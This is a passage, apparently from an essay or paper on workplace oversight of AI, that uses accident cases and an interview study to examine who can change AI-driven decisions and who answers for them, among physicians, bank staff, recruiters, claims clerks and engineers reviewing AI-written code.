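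Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Computers flew the plane until its speed sensors iced over, which left the pilots in control with little time to work out what was happening. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

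The people in these cases did make mistakes, which Elish does not deny. She chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so her examples can't show how common such jobs are.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 Americans who use AI at work about who makes decisions and who has to answer for them. The six physicians in the study made the decisions and had to answer for them. Software flagged anomalies in scans or suggested diagnoses, but a radiologist said that doctors still "make the final call".

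Software now approved or refused loans, but the five bank employees were still responsible for the decisions and had to explain them to customers, often without knowing the reasons. One said of customers who had been turned down, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two of the five, both branch managers, described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical crisis. In the managers' professional judgement, the software had not properly taken these circumstances into account, but they could do little to correct it.

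A recruiting director had more freedom to depart from the AI's recommendation, but colleagues would expect an explanation for doing so, whereas nobody had to explain following it. An overseer in this position will overrule the AI less often than she thinks she should. That might even improve hiring if Hoffman and colleagues are right about managers' judgement, but it also makes the director a weak protection against the software's mistakes.

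| Overseer | Can this person change the outcome? | Who has to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician with diagnostic software** | Yes | The physician |
| **Recruiting director** | Yes, but has to justify it | The director |
| **Bank employee explaining a loan decision** | Hardly ever | The employee, to the customer |
| **Safety driver in a self-driving car** | Only by reacting within seconds | The driver, in court |
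| **Engineer reviewing AI's code** | Yes, with enough time to read it | Usually the engineer |

Sixteen interviews are too few to show who usually gets which kind of post. Lee and colleagues also found each arrangement in a different industry, so the pattern may come from the industry rather than the workers' rank. But the physicians had a licence and knowledge that their employers could not easily replace. The bank employees had neither, and the banks' software had already taken over the part of their work that required judgement.

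The decision-rights view suggests another way companies allocate these posts, in which whoever chooses the system can also choose who oversees it. A self-interested head of claims would want to keep the authority to settle the few claims that matter and would ask a clerk to approve the rest. If the clerk has to approve 500 settlements in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each. Her name will be on the file when one turns out to be fraudulent, so the head of claims has a reason to keep her in the job even if nobody needs her judgement and she never catches an error.

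A company may have a clerk sign off on an AI's work even if no manager is acting selfishly, because the law requires a signature and clerks are low-paid. To tell whether self-interest or the legal requirement explains the arrangement, a researcher would have to check whether the company responds to an error by disciplining the person who could have prevented it or only the person who signed. The clerk's job is insecure in either case, because she has no authority that would make her hard to replace, and the company can drop the signature if the law changes or the software improves.

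Managers do not always get the better posts. The branch managers supervised staff but evidently had little say over the loan software, and they ended up explaining its decisions along with everyone else. A manager's rank lets her keep using her own judgement only if it comes with some control over the system.

### Engineers who review AI's code

Software engineers are an important test case because coding agents now write programs on their own, and the engineer's job has moved towards directing them and checking the results. Xu and colleagues treat this as oversight that firms really need, citing studies in which programmers with an AI assistant worked much faster but their code needed more careful review.

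An engineer who can reject a change before customers see it has real authority, and she can often run automatic tests as well as read the code. But if there is too much code to review, she may end up approving changes she hasn't read. Suppose she can carefully review 300 lines an hour, or 2,400 in an eight-hour day. If her AI agents write 10,000 lines a day, she can review only about a quarter of them, and her approval of the rest means little. The company can then slow the agents down, hire more reviewers, or accept the risk and hold her responsible for it.

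Farach suggests that each AI agent, like each human employee, might require some supervision time that no technology can remove, but warns that this must be tested separately. If the suggestion is right, an engineer whose agents each take 2% of her time could direct at most fifty. That would limit how far a company could shrink its engineering staff, unless it let agents check one another and accepted the mistakes they missed.

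Companies have mostly given the job of overseeing AI to engineers they already had. This makes sense because a reviewer needs experience, but engineers used to get that experience by writing the simple programs that AI now writes. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced workers they still value if AI does the work that used to train them. A shortage of experienced engineers would benefit current ones. A senior engineer who decides that her team no longer needs juniors may be right about this year's work, but her decision also means that in ten years few people will be able to take over her job.
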